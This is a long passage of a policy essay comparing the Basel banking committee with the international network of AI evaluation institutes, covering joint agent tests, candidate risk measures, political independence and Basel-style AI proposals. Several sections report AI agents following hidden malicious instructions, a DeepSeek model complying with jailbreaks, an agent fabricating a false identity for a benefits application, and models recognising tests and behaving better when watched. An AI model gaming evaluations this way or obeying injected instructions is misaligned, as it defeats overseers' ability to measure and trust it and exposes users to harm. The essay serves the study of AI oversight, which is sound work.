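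Canada's evaluators found that agents seemed harder to trick with hidden instructions in Farsi than in English, but this was because the agents often failed to operate the tools. They would start a harmful task and be unable to finish it. The evaluators expected the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they became more competent. A safety score that doesn't separate safety from incompetence would therefore be highest for some of the least capable models.

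Two other AI models graded the agents. They disagreed with human graders in about 23% and 28% of cases on average, and were usually more lenient. When an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, the human graders counted it as a failure, but the models sometimes passed it. The human graders also disagreed among themselves, for example about whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name.

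Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the cyber part with two open models. They used a version of Cybench that CAISI had built and an easier set of 79 challenges called Intercode. Each institute varied a few settings and kept the rest the same. The choice of benchmark affected success far more than changes to the instructions or the loss of a single tool. One model did worse when its answers were more random, but the analysis and the list of findings differ on which one.

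Luck strongly affected the results. One model solved 39 of the 79 Intercode challenges in some of its ten attempts but not in others, and the other model had similarly mixed results on 45. Faults in the test environment appeared in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. In one challenge, the instructions misnamed a file, and that mistake alone caused four of ten attempts to fail.

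Members fixed some problems that an institute working alone might have missed. But these exercises were designed to improve methods, and the institutes never had to say whether a model was too dangerous to release.

In June 2026 Singapore and South Korea reported a test that came closer to Basel's exercise. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 everyday office and customer-service tasks with no attacker. The two countries' institutes agreed on the scenarios, then built separate test environments to learn whether the environment changed the findings. None of the three agents tested completed every scenario correctly and safely.

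They also dealt with the problem Canada had found in Farsi. An agent that never sends an email cannot leak anything in it, so the graders left that question out of its safety score. But leaving questions out can also distort the score. If an agent reaches only two of ten risky steps and handles both well, its safety score is 100%, although the test hasn't measured how it would handle the other eight. Baek and colleagues therefore also record how many questions they left out.

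### What the members have agreed on paper

In February 2026, the members published points that include several lessons from these tests. They recommend that evaluators state their purpose, make their tests repeatable and decide whether to measure a model's best performance or its typical one. Evaluators should also check transcripts for faults, report their uncertainty and consider other languages and cultures, as the AI Security Institute explains. NIST called the points a "preliminary consensus" and noted that they resemble CAISI's own draft practices.

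The members also listed five questions on which they had not settled:

- whether an evaluation should start from a risk model, a theory of how the ability it measures could lead to harm
- which measurements to prioritise when money and staff are short
- how much to publish about methods that could help an attacker
- how flexible a standard report template should be
- how to test a whole AI system, including its tools, and not only the model inside it

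By July, three members had each published an answer to one of these questions. According to the AI Security Institute, Singapore wrote about testing systems, Canada about what to share and France about priorities. The report template and the risk model were still unaddressed, and a minimum standard would most need the risk model.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the July guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, settles many practical matters. For example, an evaluator who keeps rewording instructions until the model does well should not report the model's score on the same questions. The network's members suggest using two to five questions for exploration, then 70–80% of the rest for adjusting the test and 20–30% for the final score. An evaluator with 500 questions might explore with 4, adjust with about 370 and report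 on about 125.

They also say that scoring should always be the same for every model, but that the instructions may differ if the aim is to find out the most each model can do. This distinction would have explained the 2024 reading scores, but it would not have settled which aim the three institutes should adopt. Evaluators should check automatic graders against human graders and keep complete logs, including those of the automatic grader.

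The guidance doesn't cover how to build a new test, or how to assess whether a model is inclined to behave badly or helps people do a task better than an ordinary internet search would. The last two matter a great deal in deciding whether a model is dangerous. These gaps, and the lack of advice on interpreting results, leave the Network roughly where bank supervisors would have been if they had agreed on how to audit a balance sheet but not on what to weigh or how much capital was enough.

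### Four requirements for an AI ratio

A common minimum standard for AI would need a measure that everyone defines the same way and that stays informative after developers start optimizing for it. Different laboratories should get similar results from the same model, and the threshold should have some connection to harm. Basel's capital ratio didn't fully meet these requirements, so an AI measure need not either, but none of the four leading candidates yet comes close to meeting them all.

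Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the easiest measure to define. For most language models it is about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is almost four times the level at which EU law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk.

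Anyone with the developer's records can repeat this calculation, but it predicts danger poorly. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, released in 2025, took about 7 × 10²⁴ operations by the same formula, which is below the EU level, yet it is much better than Llama 3.1 at competition mathematics. Developers can make a small model more capable by training it on a large model's answers or letting it think for longer before it replies. Compute is useful for deciding which models to examine, just as a bank's size helps a supervisor decide where to send examiners, but a minimum standard based on compute would soon go out of date.

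Scores on tests of dangerous abilities are closer to what governments care about. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) object in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that an ability is a source of risk and not a measure of it. A score has to go into a model that estimates the likelihood and severity of harm.

Suppose 1,000 criminals a year try to break into hospital networks and 2% succeed. If an AI model raises that to 3%, it causes ten more break-ins a year. If its safeguards stop 80% of the criminals from using it, it causes only two more. The model could get the same score on a hacking test with or without those safeguards. The number of additional break-ins depends on how many criminals there are and how strong the safeguards are, which the test does not measure.

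Touzet and colleagues outline a system in which developers build such risk models, independent experts audit them and regulators compare the results with a limit set by society. A major strength of this system is that it expresses AI risk in units of harm, as capital does for banks. But Basel II also relied on firms' own risk models, and banks disagreed most about the risk of governments defaulting, which is rare. AI disasters are rarer still, so experts' estimates could easily differ by a factor of ten or a hundred.

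A limit on dangerous abilities would also give developers a reason to want low test scores. At present they often compete for high scores and help evaluators bring out a model's full abilities. If a high score could block a release, a developer might ask the model fewer questions or give it worse tools. Banks are tempted instead to overstate their capital, but supervisors have had decades to learn how they do it.

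### Models that notice the test

Unlike a loan under review by a bank examiner, an AI model might behave differently when it is being tested. The members acknowledge in their July guidance that cues in a test can change a model's behaviour, and that a model may recognise a test without saying so. Measuring this silent recognition is still an open research problem. Evaluators should report any sign of it they see.

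In the English tasks of the joint tests, Seah and colleagues found at least two cases for Model A and five for Model B in which the agent appeared to detect that it was in a simulation. In one case, the agent generated a false identity for an American social security application, then added a warning that people should use such simulations responsibly. Baek and colleagues found this kind of behaviour again in 2026, although they had built their test environments from widely used software to make them realistic.

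The agent with the false identity may have committed the fraud because it thought nothing was real, which would make it look more dangerous than it is. But a model that behaves well because it suspects it is being tested looks safer than it is. If a model misbehaves in 10% of ordinary cases, but recognises 60% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, evaluators will see misbehaviour in only 4% of tests. They cannot correct this figure unless they know what share of the tests the model recognised.

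More realistic tests and monitoring of a model in ordinary use both help, but neither gives a supervisor as much certainty as counting a bank's shares. For now, a bad score is stronger evidence than a good one, because a model that has shown a dangerous ability certainly has it.

### Task length and safeguards

Another candidate is the length of task that a model can complete. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. If a model succeeds on 80% of tasks that take a person one hour and 50% of those that take four, its time horizon is four hours.

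This measure uses a unit that everyone understands, and one scale covers weak and strong models. But the result depends on which tasks and which people the evaluator chooses. The same model would have a horizon of one hour if the evaluator required 80% success. Testing much longer tasks also means paying people to spend weeks on them. The biggest weakness is the link to harm. A model that can do a month of bookkeeping may not be able to do a month of hacking, so a long horizon is a reason to examine a model more closely but a poor reason to forbid it.

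Safeguard strength resembles capital most closely, because more of it is better and it protects the public from a danger. An evaluator could measure it by how many hours a skilled team needs to make a model help with something forbidden. The number would depend heavily on the team, so if one institute breaks a model's safeguards in two hours and another needs twenty, the difference may be due to the testers.

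In the joint tests, Model A handled between 33% and 57% of the same tasks safely, depending on the language. A single figure would hide the weakest language, which attackers could choose to use. They can also retrain a copy of an open model to remove its safeguards, and a strong result on the developer's version then offers little protection.

| Measure | Same definition everywhere | Still informative as a target | Same result in different hands | Link to harm |
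|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ratio | Yes, with national options | Partly | Yes with fixed weights, less with banks' own models | Direct, since capital absorbs losses |
| Training compute | Yes | Partly | Yes, with the developer's records | Weak |
| Dangerous-ability score | Only after agreement on tests and effort | Doubtful | Good on easy tests after debugging, largely unknown on hard ones | Needs a risk model |
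| Task length | Mostly | Unknown | Depends on the tasks and people chosen | Weak |
| Safeguard strength | Not yet | Partly | Depends on the testers' skill | Fairly close, except for open models |

A workable standard would probably combine several of these measures. It could use compute to determine which models need testing, then require safeguards of a certain strength for any model with a dangerous ability. The 1988 ratio also combined a definition of capital with a list of weights, and members had to negotiate both. Some proposals for AI go further and copy the idea of a capital buffer.

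The Network could find out how ready it is by repeating Basel's 2013 exercise. Each institute would test the same ten or so open models for one dangerous ability, choosing its own software and level of effort, and say which results it found alarming. Singapore and South Korea have already shown how to run one set of scenarios through two separate test environments. If the institutes ranked the models in roughly the same order but disagreed about the level of danger, their results would be much like the banks' in 2013.

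## Political independence tested by events

Officials who agree on a measure can still come under pressure from their own governments over what they test and whom they tell. The central banks of Britain, France and Japan were not independent when the G10 governors created the Basel Committee in 1974, and did not become independent until years after the 1988 Accord. Accounts of Basel nevertheless often credit central bank independence with keeping political pressure away.

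### When central banks became independent

A government that controls interest rates can cut them before an election and deal with the inflation later. Countries make their central banks independent mainly to remove this temptation.

A 1957 federal law freed West Germany's Bundesbank from government instructions. The American case is less clear-cut. Congress founded the Federal Reserve in 1913, but the Treasury secretary sat on its board until 1936, and during and after the Second World War the Fed held interest rates down to make government borrowing cheap. An agreement with the Treasury ended that policy in 1951. The governors serve terms of up to 14 years, and the law lets the president dismiss them only "for cause". Even so, President Nixon pressed the Fed chairman to loosen monetary policy before the 1972 election.

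| Country | Central bank free to set interest rates | Who supervised banks in 1974 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | In practice since 1951 | The Federal Reserve, a Treasury bureau and the federal deposit insurer |
| West Germany | 1957 | A federal office under a ministry, helped by the Bundesbank |
| France | 1994 | A commission tied to the central bank |
| Britain | 1997 | The Bank of England |
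| Japan | 1998 | The Ministry of Finance, with inspections by the Bank of Japan |

Britain supplied the Committee's first two chairmen and worked out a definition of capital with the Americans in 1987. Throughout that time the Chancellor of the Exchequer, a politician, set British interest rates.

### Interest rates and supervision

A central bank's freedom to set interest rates does not protect a supervisor who wants to close a bank. A minister may want to spare the bank because its failure would put people out of work or embarrass the government. Suppose a bank has lost $50 million of its depositors' money and will lose another $100 million if it keeps lending for two more years. Waiting would triple the loss but might delay the bank's failure until after the next election.

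Governments have often treated independence in monetary policy separately from independence in bank supervision. The Bundesbank was among the world's most independent central banks, but the German office that licensed banks answered to a ministry. The 1998 law that confirmed the Bank of England's control of interest rates also moved bank supervision from the Bank to a new agency, the Financial Services Authority. Supervision returned to the Bank only in 2013.

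The Basel Committee first asked for supervisors to have "operational independence" in its 1997 Core Principles, 22 years after its first meeting. The current version says that neither the government nor the industry should interfere in a supervisor's decisions. The head should have a minimum term, and the government should be able to dismiss the head only for reasons set out in law. It should publish its reasons for any dismissal. No one should be able to use the supervisor's budget to influence its work.

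Neither UK AISI nor CAISI would pass this test. Each is part of a government department, and no law gives its director a fixed term. The EU's AI Office is better protected from national governments, because the EU treaties forbid members of the European Commission from taking instructions from them. But the AI Office still has political superiors in the Commission, which also negotiates trade with the United States.

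Several founding members of the Basel Committee would also have failed the test of political independence. The Committee began recommending independence long after it wrote the Concordat and the Accord, so a club can evidently start without it.

### A subject ministers left alone

When Paul Volcker wanted the Committee to bring capital rules closer together in 1984, there were independent central banks on both sides. The Federal Reserve, which was independent, had an ally in the Bank of England, which was not. Germany, whose central bank was also independent, opposed the work alongside France and Japan. Five countries are too few to prove much, but their banks' interests explain the two sides better than their central banks' legal status does.

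Bank supervision was also protected because few politicians found it interesting. Goodhart notes that even the central bank governors mostly left the supervisors alone. A minister had little to gain from arguing over how to count a minority stake in a foreign subsidiary. The members could change their minds in a meeting without having to explain themselves to the press the next day.

This protection from politics disappeared whenever banks were in the news. Congress intervened in 1983, after the Latin American debt crisis. After the 2008 crisis, G20 leaders gave the Committee until the end of 2010 to write new capital rules, and it met the deadline with Basel III. Basel II, written without a comparable crisis, had taken five years, from 1999 to 2004.

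Distance from politics helped supervisors build habits of cooperation over the eight years the Committee met before Congress intervened. Pressure from politicians later pushed them into agreements that cost banks money, so political attention was not purely harmful to the Committee.

The AI institutes have had no such quiet period. A prime minister announced the first of them at a summit. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model led to crisis meetings among finance ministers and central bankers, who feared that someone would use it against the financial system. Evaluators may find scoring a hacking test as tedious as supervisors found minority stakes, but heads of government now want to know the result.

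### New names and new instructions

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December the Network's members also dropped "safety" from its name (MLex, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’*).

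A new name alone is weak evidence of political interference. The Basel Committee was originally called the Committee on Banking Regulations and Supervisory Practices, and its change of name is not generally seen as a loss of independence. UK AISI tested models for dangerous cyber and chemical abilities both before and after its name changed.

The American change went further because new instructions came with it. Lutnick told CAISI to help industry develop voluntary standards and to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. A common minimum standard for AI models would probably require foreign governments to regulate American technology. If CAISI's officials follow their instructions, they will oppose any such standard that Washington considers burdensome.

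NIST repeated the theme in February 2026, when it announced the points on testing that the Network's members had agreed. It promised to advocate for American interests and said CAISI took part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Other members may have similar aims but say less about them. The Federal Reserve also looked after American banks at Basel, and in 1983 Congress told its chairman to encourage other countries to strengthen their banks' capital. But that instruction pushed the American delegates towards a common standard, while CAISI's instruction gives its delegates a reason to resist one.

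The administration's policy has also changed quickly. In January 2025 Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety, the basis for much of the American institute's work. By June 2026 he was asking developers to show the government their models early. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, treats this as a sharp reversal. An institute that depends on the president's policy can gain or lose importance suddenly, so foreign partners cannot plan for either change.

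### CAISI's directors and its work on Chinese models

CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026, Collin Burns left the post less than a week after his appointment. Sources told *The Washington Post* that the administration had pushed him out because he used to work at Anthropic, with which it was in a dispute (Сизов, 2026, *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*). His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's science office during Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months, leaving the agency without a permanent head (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

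The reported reason for Burns's departure is more troubling than the turnover. If a past job at one developer disqualifies a director while the government is quarrelling with that developer, candidates will conclude that they need to stay on good terms with the White House. But the account of Burns's departure rests on unnamed sources, and CAISI gave no reason for Fall's departure, which may have been purely personal. The Core Principles call for governments to publish the reasons for a dismissal, partly so that outsiders do not have to guess.

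Who leads an agency matters less if the agency is losing its role. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate the handling of cybersecurity vulnerabilities. Сизов writes that CNBC noticed CAISI was not among the agencies named, although assessing the cyber risks of AI models is part of CAISI's job.

CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models illustrate a milder kind of political influence. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told CAISI to examine Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship. That September, CAISI published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with American ones. When evaluators used a common method of getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents built on that DeepSeek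 model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks.

Lutnick said the findings showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Politicians chose the subject and drew conclusions from the results, but the evaluators did the measuring. The political involvement does not make the numbers wrong. DeepSeek's models are open, so any institute can download them and repeat the tests, and a gap between 94% and 8% is too large for small differences in method to explain.

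An institute's choice of which models to report on still affects what the public learns. Suppose it tests five domestic and five foreign models and finds two serious flaws in each group. If it publishes only the foreign results, its statements will all be true, but readers will think only foreign models have flaws. The Basel Committee reduces this problem by having officials from other countries peer-review every member, but the Network has no equivalent.

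### The British testers lose access

The most serious test of the institutes' position came in September 2026, when the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from UK AISI.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved American organisations, without giving it to UK AISI |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, which UK AISI tests that week |
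| 22 September | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| 24 September | *Politico* reports the White House's request |
| 25 September | A British official confirms the report to Bloomberg |
| 11 October | *The Telegraph* reports that the White House has dropped the request |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5.1, which anyone may use, is the same model as Mythos 5.1 with stronger safeguards in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. UK AISI could have tested Fable 5.1 like any other customer, but an evaluator who wants to know how much damage a model could do needs a version that does not refuse to try, which in this case was Mythos 5.1. Jones reports that Mythos 5.1 was the first model Anthropic released without submitting it to the British institute.

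Anthropic let METR, a private American tester, examine Mythos 5.1 before its release, but not the British government's experts. METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days, received its scores on 212 benchmarks and interviewed a member of Anthropic's staff. It was assessing how far the model could automate AI research, under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the summary before METR approved it.

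The request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official told *Politico* that the government wanted to review new models first, "because they're American companies", and had done so with every new frontier model. The official also said the government needed to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners.

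The security argument has some force. A model that is very good at finding flaws in software will find them in American hospitals and power companies, and their defenders would like time to fix the flaws before more people can use the model. But the British testers are a small, vetted group, and their skill might help the same defenders by uncovering a dangerous ability that the Americans had missed. Withholding the model from them makes sense mainly if the White House feared a leak or wanted the British to depend on American results.

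The claim of a consistent policy is harder to reconcile with the events. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in the same week that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, although OpenAI rated Astra's cyber capability as "critical". American agencies may have finished with Astra early, or OpenAI may have interpreted the government's wishes differently. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes fears of growing protectionism among American developers. If those fears are correct, the companies are at least partly responsible.

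Anthropic explained briefly that only American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 for now and that it was coordinating with the government to expand access at home and abroad. The company had a strong reason to be cautious, because export restrictions had forced it to withdraw two earlier models in June. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions only at the end of that month, after Lutnick said he was satisfied with the company's security plans. A request from the same government three months later would have been hard to refuse, whatever its legal status.

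The British government said little in public. The Cabinet Office told reporters that UK AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and other companies. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), citing *The Telegraph*, reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, privately lobbied Washington. The restored access covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Straits Times, carrying a Reuters report, interpreted the change as a softer stance on international safety work. Two days earlier, Trump's Super Intelligence Force had said that developers must report security incidents.

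Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the *Politico* and *Telegraph* reports. Anthropic had been withholding Mythos 5.1 since 1 September, so the gap for that model was about 40 days. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that UK AISI would not get to test the three models launched on 22 September. If so, UK AISI permanently lost the chance to test them before deployment, because the public had already been using them for 19 days when the White House changed its mind.

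Cooperation with OpenAI, at least, seems to have recovered. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026, describes tests on a simulated company network with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. An outsider cannot switch off the safeguards of a closed model, so OpenAI must have helped.

### Who controlled access

The episode is strong evidence that a foreign government can cut off an institute's access to models without passing a law, publishing an order or giving notice. UK AISI depended on developers that were unwilling to defy the White House. More independence from British ministers would not have helped it, and a minister's lobbying apparently restored its access.

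More independence for CAISI might have helped, because its dependence on the American government leaves the British institute exposed. CAISI's officials still could not have overruled the White House's request to the companies, but a law protecting their right to exchange findings with foreign institutes would have let them tell their British colleagues what CAISI's tests had found. Bank supervisors have that right in most countries.

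One case is not enough to estimate how often such interruptions will happen. If they occur at random and at a steady rate, and the one in September 2026 was the only one in the three years since UK AISI opened, then by standard statistics the true rate could be anywhere between less than one a century and almost two a year. The count is itself uncertain, because the June export restrictions also barred foreign users, and a developer that quietly declines to offer a model may never make the news. The rate is also unlikely to be steady, since governments take more interest in models as their capabilities grow.

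The case is also limited as evidence because Britain is a close ally with the best-funded institute in the Network, and its minister could get officials in Washington to listen. Kenya or Singapore might have waited longer, or might never have had such access.

### Going first

Under banking's Concordat, the home authority takes the lead in judging whether a foreign branch is solvent, because it can see the whole bank. By that standard, the American claim to examine American models before anyone else is not outrageous. But the White House left out the home authority's duty in return to tell the host authority about serious problems.

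Whether a similar rule for AI would be of any use to the host would depend on timing. Trump's June 2026 order asks developers to give the government access for up to 30 days. Suppose a developer finishes a model 30 days before its planned release and the American agencies use all of that time. The British institute then gets no access until release day. If the British need ten business days, as METR had, either the Americans must finish within 16 days or the developer must delay the release. The developer would prefer that the Americans finish early, and they can insist on a delay only by upsetting the company.

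Both governments could also test at the same time, as they did with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. Simultaneous testing takes no extra time and lets each side check the other's results. However, it doesn't let the home government test first, which the White House wanted in September.

A written rule would not have stopped a president from ignoring it, but it would have let other members object to the breach on their own behalf. Instead, the two governments settled the matter privately, and the next dispute can also start without a written rule.

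### American bank supervisors under pressure

Bank supervisors' independence has also been tested recently. On 18 February 2025 Trump signed an executive order requiring independent agencies, which Congress had set up at some distance from the president, to send important draft rules to the White House for review. The order also bars their staff from adopting an interpretation of the law that contradicts the president's or the attorney general's.

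The order exempts the Federal Reserve's decisions on interest rates but expressly includes its supervision and regulation of banks. This separates monetary policy from supervision, as Germany did with the Bundesbank and its supervisory office. An American delegate can still agree to a text in Basel, but the US rule that puts it into effect may first have to satisfy the White House.

Ten days later Michael Barr stepped down as the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, more than a year before his term in that role was due to end. He had said in January that a dispute over his position could distract the Federal Reserve. He stayed on as a governor, which let him vote against the capital package of March 2026. Michelle Bowman, whom Trump chose to replace him as vice chair, led the work on that package.

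In August 2025 the president signed another executive order, directing bank regulators to remove "reputation risk", the danger that a customer will give a bank a bad name, from their guidance and manuals. Supporters of the order said examiners had used the idea to make banks drop lawful customers for political reasons. The Federal Reserve had already announced in June that its examiners would stop using it. Still, a president was deciding what examiners may look for, which is close to what the Core Principles mean by interference, even if the decision was reasonable.

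The courts have mostly dealt with the related question of whether the president may dismiss the heads of independent agencies. In May 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump remove members of two labour boards while their cases continued, but it set the Federal Reserve apart as a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity". That August Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denied. A district court blocked the dismissal, an appeals court refused to lift the block, and the Supreme Court left her in office while it considered the case.

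Other financial supervisors had less protection. In April 2025 Trump dismissed two of the three board members of the National Credit Union Administration, which supervises lenders owned by their customers. A district court ruled in July that the dismissals were unlawful, but an appeals court let them stand while it considered the case.

The February order has proved hard to challenge in court. The Democratic Party sued over its effect on the Federal Election Commission, and a judge dismissed the case in June 2025 because the White House had not yet given the commission any instruction. A bank supervisor might likewise have to wait for an instruction from the president before a court would hear a complaint, and by then might prefer to comply or resign.

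Governors vote on both interest rates and capital rules, so a court that protects them from dismissal also protects part of their supervisory work. The Federal Reserve also pays its own costs from its income, and its powers come from statutes that only Congress can repeal. A president who wants different bank supervision usually has to wait for vacancies and get nominees through the Senate. Lutnick, by contrast, changed CAISI's name and mission through a press statement alone.

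## Proposals to copy Basel for AI and the objections

Some people want to build a Basel-style system for AI even though the institutes lack bank supervisors' legal protections. They argue by analogy that because banking and AI are alike in some respects, an arrangement that worked for banks may work for AI. Both industries cross borders, for example, which is a reason to want common rules but doesn't show that governments would agree on them. An analogy is better evidence when it explains how the arrangement worked, because people can then check whether it could work the same way for AI.

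### Who would build what

Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, made an early proposal in *Foreign Affairs* in 2023. Their Geotechnology Stability Board would watch for ways AI could upset international stability and coordinate governments' responses. They modelled it on the Financial Stability Board, through which the G20 countries have watched for threats to the whole financial system since 2009. Suleyman was running an AI company at the time, and he and Bremmer wanted technology companies to help govern AI because they control so much of it.

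The Financial Stability Board is an odd first model for an AI body, because much of its work is coordinating other bodies. One of these is the Basel Committee, which it can ask for rules on banks. A stability board for AI would have no equivalent to ask, because no committee yet writes minimum standards for AI developers.

Pablo Hernández de Cos, then the Basel Committee's chair, made a broader proposal in an interview with the Financial Times (2024), urging world leaders to use financial regulation as a blueprint for AI. He warned that AI "could change the course of history, not necessarily for the good". He credited "really remarkable" cooperation with keeping the financial system stable through a pandemic and two wars. As chair, he knew the Committee's work well, but he also had a reason to praise it. Ten months before the interview, Silicon Valley Bank had collapsed and the Swiss government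 had arranged an emergency sale of Credit Suisse, even though the bank met the Basel minimums.

Verdict, a business technology magazine, asked analysts and executives about the idea. One of them, Luke Budka, predicted that countries would not reach a global consensus because some want to encourage innovation and others want to restrict AI. Bank supervisors also disagreed for years before the 1988 Accord, so early disagreement is weak evidence that countries will never agree. Budka also objected that anyone can run an open model on a personal computer, which is harder to answer.

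Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) compares finance with civil aviation, nuclear power, climate science and particle physics. The company, which sells AI and would benefit from compatible rules across countries, concluded that which institution to copy matters less than what AI governance needs to do, such as set common standards and monitor severe risks. Christina Parajon Skinner, the legal scholar who wrote the finance chapter, finds that the financial bodies have coordinated ideas fairly well. She also finds that they are easy for outside interests to capture, because unelected officials write the standards and the public can hardly find out who is in the working groups.

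Skinner also expects stricter standards to raise more questions about legitimacy. This is a serious problem for AI, since a standard with any force might delay a famous product. Basel's members worked in obscurity for years before they agreed on anything that cost banks much money.

The same chapter covers the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and may be a better model than Basel for part of the problem. It has had more trouble than Basel in getting countries to comply, partly because many more countries have money laundering than have large international banks. AI development resembles international banking, with a small number of large firms in a few countries, but AI misuse is closer to money laundering because a criminal can use a model almost anywhere. A club of countries with frontier developers could cover development but would still miss much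 of the misuse.

Basel's history also gives reasons not to attempt an international standard too soon. Basel's members agreed that a banking crisis was bad and roughly what one looked like, whereas governments still disagree about which AI dangers matter most. Consensus took so long to build that nobody should count on a similar process to slow AI development. Consensus among firms and officials also does little about people who intend to cause harm. On this view, the useful work for now is writing voluntary standards, which trains staff and sets an agenda for a later agreement. The Network's guidance on testing is a good example of such work.

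### Buffers for models

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) is the most detailed adaptation of Basel to AI policy. Macroprudential rules address dangers that build up across many banks, such as a lending boom, while ordinary supervision covers one bank at a time. Mehta argues that AI policy has concentrated on single models and neglected dangers that build up across companies. The proposed system would cover models that developers use internally, because these are often the most capable and are barely regulated.

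In its first layer, company evaluators, outside researchers and government testers would warn a government coordinator about four kinds of problem: dangerous abilities, signs that a model is escaping control, security breaches, and hidden flaws in a model's training. The coordinator would pass each warning to a group of specialists with a response already planned, for example cutting the model off from a network. It would also look for patterns that no single company can see, such as the same trick defeating two developers' safeguards in the same month.

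In the United States, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau would receive the reports and CAISI would do the technical work. UK AISI and the EU's AI Office would have the same role in their own jurisdictions, under a shared report format and mutual recognition. Neither American agency has the power to require such reports, so the system would start as a voluntary pilot.

The second layer sets "buffers", which are precautions that grow with a model's measured risk. One measure, Effective Compute-at-Risk, multiplies the computation used in training by two factors between 0 and 1:

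*compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach*

Autonomy is how freely the model can act, compared with the most autonomous system in the industry, and reach is how many people and systems it can affect, compared with the most widely used model. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ operations and scores it at 0.5 for autonomy and 0.1 for reach. Its compute at risk is the product of these three numbers, 5 × 10²⁴. If the developer then connects the model to more of its own systems and reach rises to 0.4, compute at risk quadruples to 2 × 10²⁵ without any retraining.

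A second measure counts the hours that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, weighted by their independence and access. Mehta provisionally counts an hour with full access to the model's internals as 1 and an hour with only the public interface as 0.2. A fully independent institute that spends 500 hours on a model would therefore add 100 hours to the score with public access and 500 with full access. Since a well-tested model needs smaller buffers, developers would have a reason to give institutes better access. The third measure, also between 0 and 1, records how consistently the model behaves safely under hostile prompts and in long tasks.

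A model with high compute at risk or poor robustness would face more audits, slower deployment, fewer tools or tighter isolation from networks. The measurements would normally cover the past weeks or few quarters, so that a developer could not escape the rules by timing a release. But controls would tighten immediately if a model crossed a danger threshold announced in advance.

These buffers are one of six mechanisms that Mehta adapts from Basel III.

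| Basel III mechanism | Purpose in banking | Version for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted capital | Absorb losses | More testing, audits and restrictions for riskier models |
| Extra rules for the largest banks | Protect the system from one bank's failure | Stricter rules for "systemically important" developers |
| Countercyclical buffers | Build up capital during lending booms | Stricter controls when abilities rise quickly across the industry |
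| Public disclosure | Let investors judge a bank | Publish compute, test results and numbers of incidents |
| Living wills | Close a failing bank in an orderly way | Plan how to interrupt or retire a dangerous model |
| Technical staff at central banks | Check what banks report | Employ machine learning experts who can check developers' reports |

The countercyclical controls would respond to an index of how fast compute at risk is growing across the main developers. Because autonomy and reach are scored relative to the industry's leaders, the main part of the index would miss a shared rise in either, which is the kind of build-up it is meant to detect. If every model became twice as autonomous, the leader would still score 1, a model half as autonomous as the leader would still score 0.5, and the total would not change. Mehta also includes results from dangerous-ability tests and agent benchmarks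 in the index, which would catch some of what the total misses.

The proposal includes a safeguard against gaming. Under the final version of Basel III, a bank that uses its own risk models cannot report risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the figure from the standard method. Developers would similarly publish their own figure for compute at risk next to one based on standard tables, and outside auditors could investigate a large gap.

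Mehta also worries that a government acting as coordinator could use safety reports to spy on companies' abilities or to punish a developer that has fallen out of favour. The paper proposes legal limits on how officials may use the reports, an oversight board, and an expiry date after which the legislature must renew the system.

### Function without form

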